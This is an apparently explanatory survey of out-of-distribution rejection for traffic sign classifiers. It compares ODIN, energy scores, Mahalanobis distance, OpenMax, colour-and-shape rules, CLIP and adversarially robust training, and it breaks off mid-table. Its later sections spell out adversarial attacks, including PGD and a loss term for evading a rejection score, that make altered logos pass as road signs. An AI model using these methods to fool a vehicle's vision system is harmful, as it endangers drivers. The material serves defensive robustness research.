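At $T = 1$, confidence depends almost entirely on the top class's lead over the second-highest class. The real sign looks much like another speed limit, so its lead is small and the logo gets slightly more confidence. No threshold can then keep the sign while rejecting the logo. At $T = 10$, the average lead over all the other classes matters more, and the sign gets more confidence than the logo.

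ODIN then nudges the thumbnail in the direction that raises the confidence of the winning class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log P_T(\hat{y} \mid x)\big)$$

The nudge tends to raise the classifier's confidence more for images of known classes than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. But ODIN still depends only on differences between class scores, so it accepts an object whose top score leads the others by a large average margin. The designer also has to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, and values that work well for one kind of unfamiliar object may work poorly for another.

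The energy score uses the level of the scores, which softmax throws away:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{v_j(x)}$$

Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give the same confidences as scores of −8, −13 and −18, but the energies are −10 and 8, so an energy threshold can reject the thumbnail that resembles none of the signs. However, training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, because adding the same number to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. The energy of a logo is therefore a by-product of training, much as its confidence is. A logo with a red patch that strongly activates one class will have low energy and pass.

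### Distance from known signs

Other methods look one step earlier, at the features, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ from which the last layer computes the class scores. Real stop signs should form a cluster in this space, and a logo should land somewhere else. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster centre:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

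Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features usually vary, so a deviation counts more in a direction where real signs hardly differ. A simpler alternative is the average distance to the few nearest training images.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced as a replacement for softmax, turns distance into a probability of "unknown". For each class it stores the average list of class scores over the training images and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances from that average. For a new thumbnail, the curve gives a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1 that is high if the thumbnail lies unusually far from class $j$. In slightly simplified form, OpenMax then moves part of each leading score to a new class 0:

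$$\hat{v}_j = v_j (1 - w_j), \qquad \hat{v}_0 = \sum_j v_j w_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives a logo scores of 10 for "stop" and 4 and 0 for two other classes, and the logo's distance from the stop signs gives a weight of 0.9. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, the score for "stop" falls to 1 and the score for "unknown" rises to 9, which gives "unknown" a probability of 99%. For a real stop sign with the same scores but a weight of 0.05, "stop" keeps a score of 9.5, so the classifier still chooses "stop".

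All of these methods depend on the network giving unfamiliar objects unusual features or scores. A network that has learned only to tell signs apart may ignore what makes a logo different from a sign, and the logo's features then fall inside a sign cluster. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Known Meets Unknown* that methods based on cluster centres struggle when unknown objects overlap with known classes.

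Masana and colleagues therefore trained the features for this purpose. Their network has no softmax and learns from pairs of images with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - y)\, D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, y \max(0,\, m - D)^2$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two images' features. If the images show the same class, $y$ is 0 and the loss pulls them together. If they show different classes, $y$ is 1 and the loss pushes them apart until they are at least $m$ away from each other. The designer can also add pairs of a known sign and some other object, which keeps the other object away from every cluster.

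### What a threshold lets through and what it loses

A designer usually sets the threshold $\tau$ using real signs that the network did not see in training. For example, to keep 95% of 1,000 such thumbnails, the designer sorts them by $s(x)$ and puts $\tau$ just below the 50 highest scores.

Masana and colleagues tested ODIN on Chinese street photographs from the Tsinghua dataset, and 22.42% of patches cut at random from the central part of the scenes passed as known signs. The rate for logos could well be higher, because a logo with a printed border and strong colours looks more like a sign than a random piece of street does.

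The balance gets worse if non-sign objects outnumber signs. Suppose the sign detector passes on 1,000 signs and 10,000 other objects. The classifier accepts 950 of the signs and 2,242 of the other objects, so 70% of the signs it reports are not signs. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but the example shows why a designer cannot judge a rejection method without knowing what the detector lets through.

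The 5% of real signs that the system rejects is its false negative rate:

$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{real signs rejected}}{\text{all real signs}}$$

The effect on a driver depends on which signs make up the 5%, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (2023) ranked images from the German benchmark by how unusual they were, and those at the top included dark, blurred and partly covered signs. Random rejections would rarely make the system miss a sign completely, because the camera captures each sign in many frames. But a faded sign behind a branch may look unusual in every frame. The system would then never report it, and the dashboard would go on showing 100 km/h where the limit has dropped to 60.

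Because every threshold trades one error against the other, researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher $s(x)$ than a randomly chosen real sign:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > s(x_{\text{sign}})\big)$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A method can have a high AUROC and still do poorly at the threshold that a car would use. ODIN's AUROC on the street patches was 96.43%, but it let more than a fifth of them through.

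### Cats, foreign signs and round red logos

Unfamiliar objects range from far cases, such as a cat or random noise, to near cases, such as a foreign sign. Masana and colleagues tested both by training on half of the Chinese sign classes and holding back 30% as unseen signs. They kept similar classes together, so speed limits, for example, were either all known or all unknown.

| Method | Street patches accepted | Unseen signs accepted | Noise accepted |
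|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 22.42% | 8.74% | 0.23% |
| Trained distances | 0.25% | 5.23% | 0.07% |
| Trained distances, with street patches in training | 0.01% | 8.65% | 0.00% |

In every row, the classifier keeps 95% of the known signs. Training the distances almost solved the problem of street patches but helped much less with unseen signs.

Unseen signs became much harder to reject when Masana and colleagues split the classes at random, repeating the split ten times. A left-turn sign could then be known while the right-turn sign was not. ODIN and the trained distances each accepted about 21% of the unseen signs, compared with 8.39% and 1.91% of the street patches, respectively. A car that crosses a border would probably meet some signs that resemble nothing at home and others that differ from a familiar sign in one detail.

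A round red logo is a far case by meaning, because it belongs to an unrelated kind of object, but it is a near case for the classifier, which uses only appearance. Random patches are a poor substitute for such logos, because a detector that searches for circles would send the classifier mostly round objects. Masana and colleagues rightly argue that street patches represent a detector's mistakes better than noise does, but patches that a real detector had wrongly picked out would be better still.

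On the German benchmark, results are often excellent for images that look little like traffic signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, tested standard methods on noise and on photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, everyday objects, plants and animals. Plain confidence reached an AUROC of 98.96%, the energy score 99.05% and the Mahalanobis distance 99.23%. *HALO* (2025) also reports strong results for most methods on unaltered pictures of textures.

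Not every method does well on far cases, however. *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* took its features from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and compared five measures of how unusual an image is. The measures separated German signs from noise with an AUROC of only 61% to 77%. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's networks had first learned from a shrunken version of ImageNet, which may have given them features that respond to more than signs.

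### Rules about colour and shape

Designers know things about signs that a classifier's training never states. A stop sign, for example, is red and has eight sides. Kirchheim and Ortmeier turned this knowledge into one logical rule for each of the 43 classes in the German benchmark:

$$\text{class}(x) = \text{stop} \;\rightarrow\; \text{colour}(x) = \text{red} \,\wedge\, \text{shape}(x) = \text{octagon}$$

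Three separate networks were trained on thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, one to predict a sign's class, one its colour and one its shape. The images didn't need relabelling, because a sign's class determines its colour and shape. If the class network labels a round logo "stop" and the shape network labels it "circle", the two labels conflict, because stop signs are octagonal.

Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which the program learns from real signs. The score adds up the weights of all the rules that the thumbnail satisfies, with a minus sign in front:

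$$s_{\text{rules}}(x) = -\sum_i w_i\, \varphi_i(x)$$

Here $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 if the thumbnail satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise. The stop sign rule has a weight of about 4.89, so breaking it raises the score by that amount. This also lets an engineer see afterwards why the system rejected an object.

To combine the rules with an existing method, Kirchheim and Ortmeier multiply this score by $p(x)$, the share of known signs that the existing method rates at least as unusual as $x$. For a very unusual object, $p(x)$ is close to 0, so even a large negative score becomes almost 0, which is the suspicious end of the scale.

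They averaged the results over ten training runs. Their error rate evidently reverses Masana and colleagues' setting. It is the share of real signs wrongly rejected when the system catches 95% of unfamiliar objects, so it is a false negative rate in the sense used above.

| Method | AUROC | Real signs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 98.96% | 3.04% |
| Energy | 99.05% | 3.58% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.23% | 1.85% |
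| Ensemble (average of several networks) | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% |
| Rules and Mahalanobis distance | 99.71% | 1.20% |
| Rules and ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |

Adding the rules to the ensemble cut the loss of real signs by 37%, but the absolute gain is small because the ensemble already lost few. Weighting the rules made little difference here. An earlier version by Kirchheim and others, which rejects anything that breaks a rule, lost 0.48% of real signs when they combined it with the ensemble.

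The rules alone do poorly because the class network gives each thumbnail a single label, so a thumbnail can break only the rule for that label. An unfamiliar object whose colour and shape happen to fit that rule gets the same score as a perfect sign. An AUROC of 86% is about what we would expect if 28% of the unfamiliar objects fitted by chance. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar objects, the system would then have to reject objects that break no rule, including nearly every real sign.

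A round red logo that the classifier labels as a speed limit probably satisfies the colour and shape rule, and a foreign speed limit sign would too. The rules should help more with a round logo labelled "stop", which the Princeton pipeline would accept. But the colour and shape networks are also closed-set classifiers, so the shape network has to assign a known shape even to an outline that was not in its training data.

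The method also needs three independent networks. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let them share most of their layers to save computation, the AUROC of the rules alone fell to 53.61%, hardly better than guessing, and adding the rules made the ensemble slightly worse. The networks presumably made the same mistakes, so an object wrongly labelled "stop" was also labelled red and octagonal.

### A class for everything else

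Instead of computing a score afterwards, a designer can add a background class and train it on examples of other things. For the German benchmark this would be class 44, and the training loss would gain a term for each background image $b$:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{signs } x} \log P(y_x \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{\text{background } b} \log P(44 \mid b)$$

Training now corrects the classifier whenever it labels one of these background images as a sign. The classifier can still mistake an object for a sign if the object is unlike any of those images.

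A few datasets have suitable labels. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, merged many collections into one with more than a million images and 454 categories, including one called "Other". Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, added four classes to their dataset of Indian road photographs for things that classifiers commonly confuse with signs: advertisements, damaged or covered signs, diversion and other road warnings, and "unknown". Advertisements are the largest class in that dataset, with 4,204 of its 14,044 labelled objects.

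The "unknown" class contains 1,773 signs that the annotators could not identify because the signs were blurred, hidden, too small or partly outside the picture. A network trained on this class learns to recognise unreadable signs, so the class is less useful for teaching it to reject sharp images of unfamiliar objects. The advertisements are billboards and other large boards, so they may not teach a network much about round logos either.

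Mishra and colleagues trained their in-car system on this dataset and ran it on a video that contained signs outside its list, along with familiar signs in unusual shapes, materials or lettering. Accuracy was 37.05%, compared with 75.33% in dense city traffic. The detector also found fewer of the signs, but most of the drop came from the classifier, mainly because it gave unknown signs confident wrong labels. The video mixes unknown signs with unusual versions of familiar ones, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how often the system should have answered "unknown". The result still shows that having an "unknown" label is not enough, and Mishra and colleagues suggest adding an energy score or a distance measure.

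Their rule for combining frames further weakens the "unknown" label, because once the system has locked in the name of a real sign, it ignores any later "unknown" for the same object. If it locks in "stop" while a logo is small and blurred, it will keep that name even if the classifier correctly rejects the logo at close range.

Training on more varied background images helps to reject images that look little like signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier trained a fourth network on a large collection of small general photographs, solely to decide whether a picture belongs with the known signs. Adding its answer as one more rule reduced the share of real signs wrongly rejected from 0.54% to 0.13%. Because this network is separate, the sign classifier keeps its accuracy, which other ways of training on unfamiliar images usually reduce.

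Training on background images may also make a classifier worse at rejecting unseen signs. When Masana and colleagues included street patches in training, the share of unseen signs accepted rose from 5.23% to 8.65%. The effect practically disappeared in their ten random splits of the classes, so it may have come from the particular split used in the first test. Neither test suggests that pictures of walls and trees teach a network to reject foreign signs. For logos, the obvious remedy is to train on logos, preferably those that the car's own detector has mistaken for signs.

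### Models that can name other objects

CLIP, the pair of networks that DiffSign uses to compare an image with a prompt, has no fixed list of classes. To classify an image, it chooses the best-fitting phrase from those the engineer has written. The engineer can add "a company logo" or "an advert for pizza" without any further training. If all the phrases name signs, however, CLIP labels every logo as a sign, just as a closed-set classifier does.

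CLIP also needs training before it can tell signs apart. When Zhao, Qi and colleagues gave it the names of their 454 categories without further training, it chose the right one for 6.6% of the test images. Describing each sign's usual setting and legal meaning raised this only to 9.7%. Training on their sign images raised it to about 95%, higher than any purely visual model they tested. But those images show only signs, and CLIP must still choose one of the 454 names.

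Adding a phrase for logos after this training might not work well. When Zhao, Qi and colleagues trained CLIP on the names alone and then added the descriptions at test time, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. They changed the wording for every class rather than adding a new class, so this is only weak evidence that the model depends heavily on the phrases used in training.

Larger vision-language models write their answers as text, so they could in principle reply "this is a coffee shop's logo". In the same study, one such model, LLaVA with seven billion parameters, scored 10.6% without sign training. With training and full descriptions it scored 97.0%, the best result of all, but the training had taught it to reply with the name of a sign. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested newer models on captions for complex signs, such as lane and direction signs. The best, InternVL3 with 78 billion parameters,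 got 68.0% right without special training, and a version with 8 billion got 54.1%.

These scores measure how well the models read signs, which is harder than noticing that something is not a sign. A model that confuses two lane signs may still recognise a famous logo. The models in both studies are also open models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

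The amount of computation is a more lasting obstacle in a car. Mishra and colleagues give the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite, which performs five trillion operations per second, as an example of the cheap chips that typically run sign recognition. Zhao, Qi and colleagues calculate that LLaVA needs about 6.2 trillion operations per image. Even at full speed, the chip would take more than a second to process one thumbnail, while a car at 50 km/h travelled 17 metres. CLIP would take about eight milliseconds on the same chip.

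*SignRAG* (Zhu and Sidhu, 2025) keeps the list of signs in a database. A vision-language model first describes the sign in words, a search finds the reference designs that best match the description, and a language model picks one of them. An operator can add a new sign by storing its design. The search would also return the closest designs for a logo, so the system can reject the logo only if the language model is allowed to answer that none of them fits. If the description mentions a brand name, that would give the language model a reason to reject the logo.

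CLIP could also supply the features for a distance score. Bhatti and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, treating six of its classes as known and four as unknown. The unknown classes included trucks and horses, which resemble the known classes of cars and deer. When they scored each image by its distance to the nearest training images, CLIP's features gave an AUROC of 87.95%, compared with 52.61% for features from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The energy score performed most consistently across the networks they compared and beat plain confidence on all of them.

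CLIP's original training data probably included many trucks and horses, which would help explain its lead. It should have the same advantage with well-known logos, but less of one with a local shop's sign. When the unknown photographs resembled the known ones, however, even the best combination, CLIP with the energy score, rejected 37.58% of the known photographs at a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown ones. A sign recognition system that rejected so many real signs would be of little use to a driver.

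## Whether rejection holds when the attacker aims at it

Most tests of rejection use unaltered pictures. Altered logos are harder to reject, because many rejection methods discard objects that the classifier labels with low confidence, and a targeted attack changes the logo until that confidence is high. An attacker who fools the classifier may therefore get past the rejection step with no extra work.

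### How one attack defeats both steps

The logit loss in the Princeton attack favors logos that score much higher for the target sign than for any other class, and that margin also gets the logo past a strict confidence threshold.

Methods that compute something more refined from the same scores can fail in the same way, as these invented numbers show.

| Thumbnail | Scores | Confidence at $T = 10$ | Energy |
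|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed limit sign | 20, 12, 0 | 0.63 | −20 |
| Logo before the attack | 20, 11, 11 | 0.55 | −20 |
| Altered logo, first outcome | 30, 8, 8 | 0.82 | −30 |
| Altered logo, second outcome | 8, −14, −14 | 0.82 | −8 |

At ODIN's higher temperature, the unaltered logo ranks below the real sign, so a threshold of 0.60 would separate them. After the attack, the logo ranks above the sign in both outcomes. An energy threshold of −15 would accept the first outcome, which has lower energy than the real sign, but reject the second. The logit loss depends only on differences between class scores, so it does not steer the optimiser towards either outcome.

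A rejection score can therefore catch an altered logo if it uses information that the attack does not control. The overall level of the scores is one example, and the distance of the features from known signs is another. But a white-box attacker who knows the score can bring it under control by adding a term to the loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\; F(x + \delta) + \mu \max\big(s(x + \delta) - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

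$s$ is the rejection score, $\tau$ its threshold and $\mu$ a weight. The second term is zero once the logo's score is below the threshold. The defence holds only if no permitted change meets both conditions, or if the optimiser fails to find one.

Rules about colour and shape would make this harder, because the attacker may have to fool three networks with one change. However, an attacker who chooses a target with the same colour and shape as the logo needs to fool only the network that predicts the class.

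### ODIN and a calibrated classifier under attack

Several of the researchers behind the logo attack later tested rejection directly. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, used classifiers for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and altered pictures from outside those classes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \alpha \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t, T))\big)$$

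The loss $\ell$ is low when the classifier gives the target $T$ high confidence, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\Pi$ keeps every colour value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8$ lets each value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, a change people hardly notice. The attack took 100 steps towards a randomly chosen class.

The group tested ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, each with a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The confidence-calibrated classifier is trained to spread its confidence evenly over all classes for synthetic images near the edges of the known classes. The table gives the share of altered outside pictures that each method failed to reject.

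| Starting pictures | ODIN, budget 8 | ODIN, budget 16 | Calibrated, budget 8 | Calibrated, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, ODIN had rejected more than 78% of the pictures in every outside collection. Its success against noise depended on the network. On a different one, nearly all the altered noise got through.

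The calibrated classifier did better, but the attack on it seems to have been weak. Doubling the budget hardly changed the figures, and Sehwag and colleagues report that even an attack with no limit did not come close to 100%. With no limit, an attacker could replace the picture with a genuine photograph of the target class, which the classifier would normally accept, so the optimiser must have missed changes that would succeed. The group suspects that the gradients gave the attack too little useful information. The 47.5% is best read as a minimum, since an attack that doesn't rely on these gradients might do better.

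### Why robust training leaves a gap

A designer could instead try to make the classifier itself resist the attack. The group attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 images that had each been altered in several steps with a budget of 8, and gave the attack the same budget. This training is a stronger form of the adversarial training that the Princeton group tried on its sign classifier in 2018.

| Starting pictures | Average confidence before the attack | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
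|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.93 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 5.1% | 0% |
| VOC12 photographs | 0.75 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.74 | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| Internet photographs | 0.74 | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 87.9% | 7.1% |

Without robust training, the attack succeeded on nearly every image, whether or not it belonged to a known class. Robust training cut the success rate to 22.9% for images of the known classes, but altered noise still reached the target in 87.9% of cases.

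Sehwag and colleagues attribute the gap to the training, in which every altered image began as a picture of a known class, so the network never learned to resist changes to other images. *HALO* supports this with a small experiment on points in a plane, where two square regions were known classes and two more were outside data. Training against attacks on the known classes protected those classes, but an attacker could still push outside points across the rejection boundary. Training against attacks on the outside data protected the outside points but left the known classes vulnerable. Only a network trained on both kinds of attack resisted both.

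A second reason is probably that a photograph of a cat contains strong evidence for "cat", which the attack has to overcome, while noise has no true class and offers little evidence for any competing class. The table mostly fits this explanation, since attacks tend to succeed more often where the initial confidence was lower. Digits are the exception, and the group suspects that their structure makes them hard to alter.

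The last column shows a limit on what an attacker can do with this. When the target was the class that the network scored as least likely, the success rate for attacks starting from noise fell from 87.9% to 7.1%, close to the 5.1% for known images. An outside picture may have no true class, but it can still resemble some classes much less than others. An attacker who wants a particular sign would do well to try many logos and keep one that the classifier already scores as somewhat similar to that sign.

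A mathematical guarantee that covers only the known classes does not protect against altered images from outside them either. Sehwag and colleagues tested provable training, which computes an upper limit on the damage that any change up to a given size can do and trains the network to lower that limit. Their network for handwritten digits assigned the attacker's target class to 0.6% of altered digits but to 72.1% of altered ImageNet photographs. The training makes the guarantee hold for changes to most digits, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for changes to photographs of other things.

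For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 15.1% for known images and 29.1% for noise, but this network classified only 66.2% of ordinary images correctly. It was trained with a budget of 2; a budget of 8 would have reduced its accuracy to 27.1%.

Certified rejection would need a guarantee about the outside pictures themselves. For a confidence threshold $t$, the designer would have to prove that

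$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_j P(j \mid x + \delta) \le t$$

for a given logo $x$, so that no change within the budget could get it accepted. Alexander Meinke, Julian Bitterwolf and Matthias Hein published work on provably robust detection of this kind in 2022. Such a proof would cover one starting picture and one budget. It would not apply to a new logo, or to an attacker who makes a larger change.

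### Training on altered outside pictures

Sehwag and colleagues then added the missing pictures to the training. They gave the CIFAR-10 classifier a background class and combined it with adversarial training:

$$L = \alpha\, \tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{known}}, y) + (1 - \alpha)\, \tilde{\ell}(x_{\text{outside}}, y_b)$$

The loss $\tilde{\ell}$ counts both an image and its altered version. Here $y$ is the correct class, $y_b$ is the background class, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The classifier learns to reject outside pictures even after an attacker has altered them. The group used only 5,000 pictures from each outside collection, the same number as in each CIFAR-10 class. When it used several collections, it gave each its own background class.

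An attack now had to avoid the background class and reach the chosen target as well. With a budget of 8, it succeeded this often:

| Outside pictures in training | ImageNet altered | VOC12 altered | Internet photographs altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 54.9% | 46.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 42.9% | 51.2% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet | 7.4% | 36.3% | 34.7% |
| VOC12 | 15.8% | 32.2% | 33.1% |
| Internet photographs | 39.1% | 54.5% | 0.9% |
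| All four collections | 8.6% | 31.6% | 1.3% |

Training on ImageNet cut the attack's success rate from 44.9% to 7.4% for other ImageNet pictures, but only to about 35% for the other two collections. Training on digits hardly helped against photographs. Training on a varied collection protects against similar pictures, which suggests that a sign classifier should train on altered logos and adverts rather than on the easiest pictures to get.

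The 0.9% for internet photographs may be optimistic. The group drew 10,000 pictures at random from one online service, so some could have appeared in both training and testing. That overlap would also explain why training on them helped so little on the other collections.

Adding the background class lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point with a single collection and by 3.1 points with all four. Attacks on the known classes succeeded about as often as before. Adversarial training lowered accuracy more, from 95.1% to 87.2% on ordinary images for the same network design.

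Much of the protection disappeared when the attacker exceeded the training budget. At a budget of 16, the success rate of attacks using ImageNet pictures rose from 7.4% to 39.1%, compared with 83.8% without the background class. With all four collections in training, altered VOC12 pictures still succeeded in 80.2% of cases.

### A test on traffic signs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, included the German benchmark among their tests. Their method, ALOE, has no background class. It trains the classifier to give all signs equal confidence when it receives an outside picture:

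$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{signs}} \max_{\delta} \big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}} \max_{\delta} \big[\text{CE}(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x + \delta),\, U)\big]$$

In both parts, the inner maximum is the worst change within the budget, which the program approximates with PGD. The first part trains the network, with weights $\theta$, to keep the right label $y$ on altered signs. The second part uses the cross-entropy CE, which is lowest when the confidences match the even distribution $U$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5, and the outside pictures came from a collection of 80 million small web images.

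The group tested the classifier on photographs of scenes, textures and CIFAR-10 objects. The table shows the share of these that it accepted as signs when the threshold kept 95% of the real signs.

| Method | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.13% | 97.59% | 99.88% | 99.99% |
| ODIN | 1.42% | 75.94% | 99.23% | 99.84% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
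| Ordinary training on outside pictures | 0.02% | 25.85% | 96.79% | 99.97% |
| Adversarial training on signs only | 1.45% | 17.96% | 92.17% | 99.49% |
| ALOE | 0.00% | 0.66% | 4.03% | 16.10% |

Every method is excellent when there is no attacker. But when an attacker changes each colour value by one brightness step, which nobody could see, the first three methods accept most or all of the outside pictures. The distance score fails as badly as confidence because Chen and colleagues wrote a separate attack for it, which changes the picture until its features resemble a sign's.

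ALOE reduces sign accuracy only slightly, which is encouraging. The ordinary classifier mislabelled 67 of the 10,000 test signs (99.33% accuracy), and ALOE mislabelled 109 (98.91%). The loss was much smaller than for the robust network that Sehwag and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, though Chen and colleagues also trained with a much smaller perturbation budget.

The acceptance rates probably overstate the danger from altered logos, because the attack also altered the real signs, which someone putting up a logo does not do. The attack lowered the classifier's confidence in real signs and raised it for outside pictures, so accepting 95% of the real signs required a looser threshold than a car would normally use.

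The attack was also easier than the one a roadside attacker needs. It raised confidence without aiming for a particular sign, so an outside picture counted as accepted whatever label it got. But the choice of pictures made rejection easier, because scenes and textures look less like signs than a round logo with a printed border does. The first difference would overstate the acceptance rate for logos and the second would understate it, so the test can't be used to predict that rate. It does show that near-perfect rejection of ordinary pictures isn't evidence of resistance to altered ones.

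### Scores that the attack does not control

A rejection score can look robust because nobody has attacked it directly. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) examined 16 rejection methods that work on an already trained classifier. They altered images of known classes to fool the classifier, without targeting the rejection score. Even so, they rated none of the methods as fully robust and only two as partly robust. Both use the Mahalanobis distance, the score that accepted every image from outside the known classes when Chen and colleagues attacked it directly.

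An altered image of a known class is also a different problem from an altered logo. A slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign, and Chen and colleagues argue that a rejection method should accept it. On CIFAR-10, the methods they tested rejected only 4% to 13% of such images at a threshold that would reject 5% of ordinary ones. A designer therefore can't count on the rejection step to catch altered signs, and a method's results on altered images of known classes are weak evidence of how it handles logos.

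In one experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, a rejection score remained effective against an attacker who took it into account. MagNet, a defence from 2017, uses autoencoders that learn to reproduce images of the known classes, and it rejects an image if the copy differs too much from the original. The attackers added this difference to their loss. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, only about 1% of altered photographs succeeded, compared with 32.3% of altered digits. The differences for photographs were around ten times the threshold, and the optimiser could not reduce them enough while also reaching the target.

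The same defence failed on CIFAR-10, where 92.5% to 97.3% of altered photographs got through. An autoencoder trained on varied colour photographs can presumably reproduce most other photographs too, so its score is a poor guide to whether an image resembles its training images. White digits on black vary much less. Traffic signs lie somewhere in between, since their designs are simple but their lighting and backgrounds vary. Even on digits, the defence weakened when the attackers first darkened the outside image to make it more like a digit's black background, which raised their success rate from zero to as much as 12%.

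Other methods measure how the score reacts when the picture changes slightly. ROSS, introduced by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, makes 25 copies of a picture with random noise and computes an existing score for each. It takes the median $S_{\text{med}}$ and the typical deviation from it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$. Here a high score means a familiar picture, and the final score is

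$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95}) \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

The threshold $S_{95}$ is the score that 95% of known images exceed. An image that scores above it gets a bonus that grows as its score becomes steadier under noise, on the theory that scores for unfamiliar images vary more. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus.

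On CIFAR-10, an attack with a budget of 8 on the outside pictures reduced the AUROC of plain confidence to 3.76%, meaning that the classifier was more confident about the altered picture than the CIFAR-10 picture in about 96% of pairs. The best version of ROSS raised the AUROC to 58.81%, still only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. At a budget of 4, ROSS reached 74.58%.

Adding more noise makes the method more robust up to a point, but worse at rejecting ordinary outside pictures. Stoica and colleagues measured this for one version of ROSS:

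| Amount of noise | AUROC without an attack | AUROC under attack, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 50.46% |

Logos are a particular problem for this idea because the Princeton attack already optimises a logo over 128 random views so that its label stays the same as the view changes. An attacker could add random noise to those views and make the logo's score steadier too. Stoica and colleagues tried an attack that averages over the noise, and it was slightly weaker than one aimed at the underlying score. But they used five noisy copies and a budget of 4, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who can make larger changes.

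*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one classifier. The first is a version of the energy score, and the second estimates the smallest change in the features that would switch the label. The third compares the confidences for the original picture, its mirror image and a slightly enlarged crop, and treats disagreement as evidence of an unfamiliar object. The method gives more weight to whichever signal is unusually high for the picture.

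TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the methods compared on each of four large ImageNet networks when the attack did not target the rejection step. But the altered images belonged to known classes, and the result doesn't show how TriScore would do against an attacker who targets all three of its signals at once.

The third signal would also need changes to work on signs. Gursoy and Mansard warn that mirroring is unsafe for classes that involve direction, digits or text. The mirror image of a left-turn sign is a right-turn sign, so a correct classifier would change its answer, and the method could treat the real sign as unfamiliar.

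### How far newer training methods have come

Methods that train on altered outside pictures have held up better. HALO extends the idea behind ALOE. For outside pictures, it minimises

$$\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, U\big) + \beta \max_{\delta}\, \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x),\, P(\cdot \mid x + \delta)\big)$$

where KL measures how much two sets of confidences differ. The first part spreads the confidence evenly over the classes for an unaltered outside picture. The second keeps the confidences from changing when an attacker alters it, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Separating the two lets a designer decide how much ordinary performance to give up for robustness. A similar pair of terms covers the known classes, along with a third term that limits the loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

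The study compared HALO with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8 and 40 attack steps. These AUROC figures are averages over six outside collections:

| Training method | No attack | Outside pictures altered | Known images altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on outside pictures | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 64.6% | 9.5% |
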